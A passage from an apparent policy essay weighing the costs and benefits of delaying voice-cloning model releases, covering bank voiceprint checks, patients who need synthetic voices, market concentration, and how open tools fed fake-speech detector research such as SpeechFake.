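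In July 2026, Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* still told customers how to set up the service that Cox had fooled, and Ulster Bank's *Voice ID* still said that "nobody can copy your voiceprint". In March 2026, outside banking, Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint* invited people who receive government payments to repeat the phrase "In Australia, my voice identifies me". These pages don't show that a cloned voice would still work. The organisations may have added detectors or other checks that the pages don't mention, as Lloyds had good reason to do after Cox's test.

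Call-back rules seem to have followed losses too. After the Fideuram fraud became public, CaraComp's *Deepfake Attack* (2026) reported that banks were adding call-backs, confirmation in an app, delays and a second approver for large transfers. CaraComp sells face recognition and gives little detail, so this is weak evidence of how many banks have changed. But none of these measures required a new invention, and critics had worried about faked recordings since VoCo in 2016.

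Regulators and companies also acted after misuse had occurred. The FCC responded within three weeks of the fake Biden call, and ElevenLabs responded soon after the 4chan clips. The speed of both responses suggests that actual misuse prompts action more reliably than predictions of it.

Researchers who build detectors are the main exception. They published a shared collection of fake speech for testing detectors in 2015, before Adobe showed VoCo. They had the skill and motive to prepare, and their work didn't require banks to inconvenience customers.

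This record suggests a low value for *a*. Banks have had more than three and a half years since Cox's test, and some apparently still haven't finished. Delaying one open model by six months would probably not have made them move faster. A credible deadline might have done so, but no bank faced one.

Public warnings carry a risk that Ovadya and Whittlestone call an "attention hazard". Telling the press that cloning could help scammers may give scammers the idea. But phone companies and platforms may not build defences unless the public is worried. A developer that stages a release can't easily avoid this hazard, because it has to explain why it is holding something back.

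### What would the delay have cost?

#### People who need a voice

A delay would have most directly harmed patients who are losing their speech. Someone with ALS may need a synthetic voice this year, and a model released a year later may come too late. No known study counts how many patients have relied on open cloning tools, so nobody can compare this harm with the sums in the formula.

A careful plan could reduce this drawback by giving patients access first. OpenAI did something like this when it let a hospital group use Voice Engine before other customers. Ovadya and Whittlestone list case-by-case approval as an option, which would suit hospitals and speech therapists. But vetting takes work. Ovadya and Whittlestone noted that researchers were checking applicants by searching for them on Google, and recommended prototyping a shared vetting system. Patients who want to keep their cloned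 voice on their own laptop would still have to wait for the model's weights to be released.

#### Power in a few companies

Developers that withhold a model can keep profiting from it, as OpenAI did with Voice Engine and Mistral does with Voxtral's cloning. A longer delay before open release would have given such companies more time without competition from free tools.

Ovadya and Whittlestone recognised this danger, and also worried that withholding research could make an advance seem more threatening than it is. They suggested that an outside body might manage shared release rules, so that no developer would decide alone. They also expected good procedures to increase openness in some cases, because companies were already keeping results private for lack of a safer way to share them.

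#### Research on detectors

Delay could also have weakened the detection of fake speech, one of the defences it was supposed to help. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025) built *SpeechFake*, a collection of more than three million fake recordings in 46 languages, using 30 open tools and 10 commercial ones. They trained and tested detectors mainly on speech from the open tools, and kept the commercial recordings for a separate test on unfamiliar generators.

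The collection matters because detectors become outdated quickly. Huang and colleagues measured each detector's "equal error rate", its error rate when it is set to pass fakes and reject real voices equally often. Guessing gives 50%. One detector trained on fakes from a 2019 collection had an error rate of 1.88% on that collection but 39.36% on SpeechFake. After it was trained on SpeechFake, the latter rate fell to 3.48%.

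Part of that improvement came from training the second version on speech from the generators in the test. In-the-Wild, a separate collection of fakes that researchers had gathered from the internet, gives a fairer comparison. The error rate there fell from 45.27% to 7.53%. On another collection, from 2024, it fell only from 41.89% to 35.02%, so newer training data helped much less with some fakes than with others.

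If developers had delayed the 30 open tools, Huang and colleagues would have had fewer recent generators to learn from. They could still have collected speech from commercial services, as they did from ten, but researchers who can run a model themselves have more freedom to clone many voices, change the settings and fine-tune the model as a criminal might.

Developers could reduce this problem by sharing recordings or private access with researchers before each stage. OpenAI found with GPT-2 that training on larger models' output made its detector more accurate, which is a good reason to share early. But it also admitted that publishing the detector would help people evade it. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) describes the same conflict. Journalists and civil society groups need detectors, but wider access to them can also teach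 adversaries more about how to beat them. A developer that stages its model's release may therefore also have to decide who gets the detector first.
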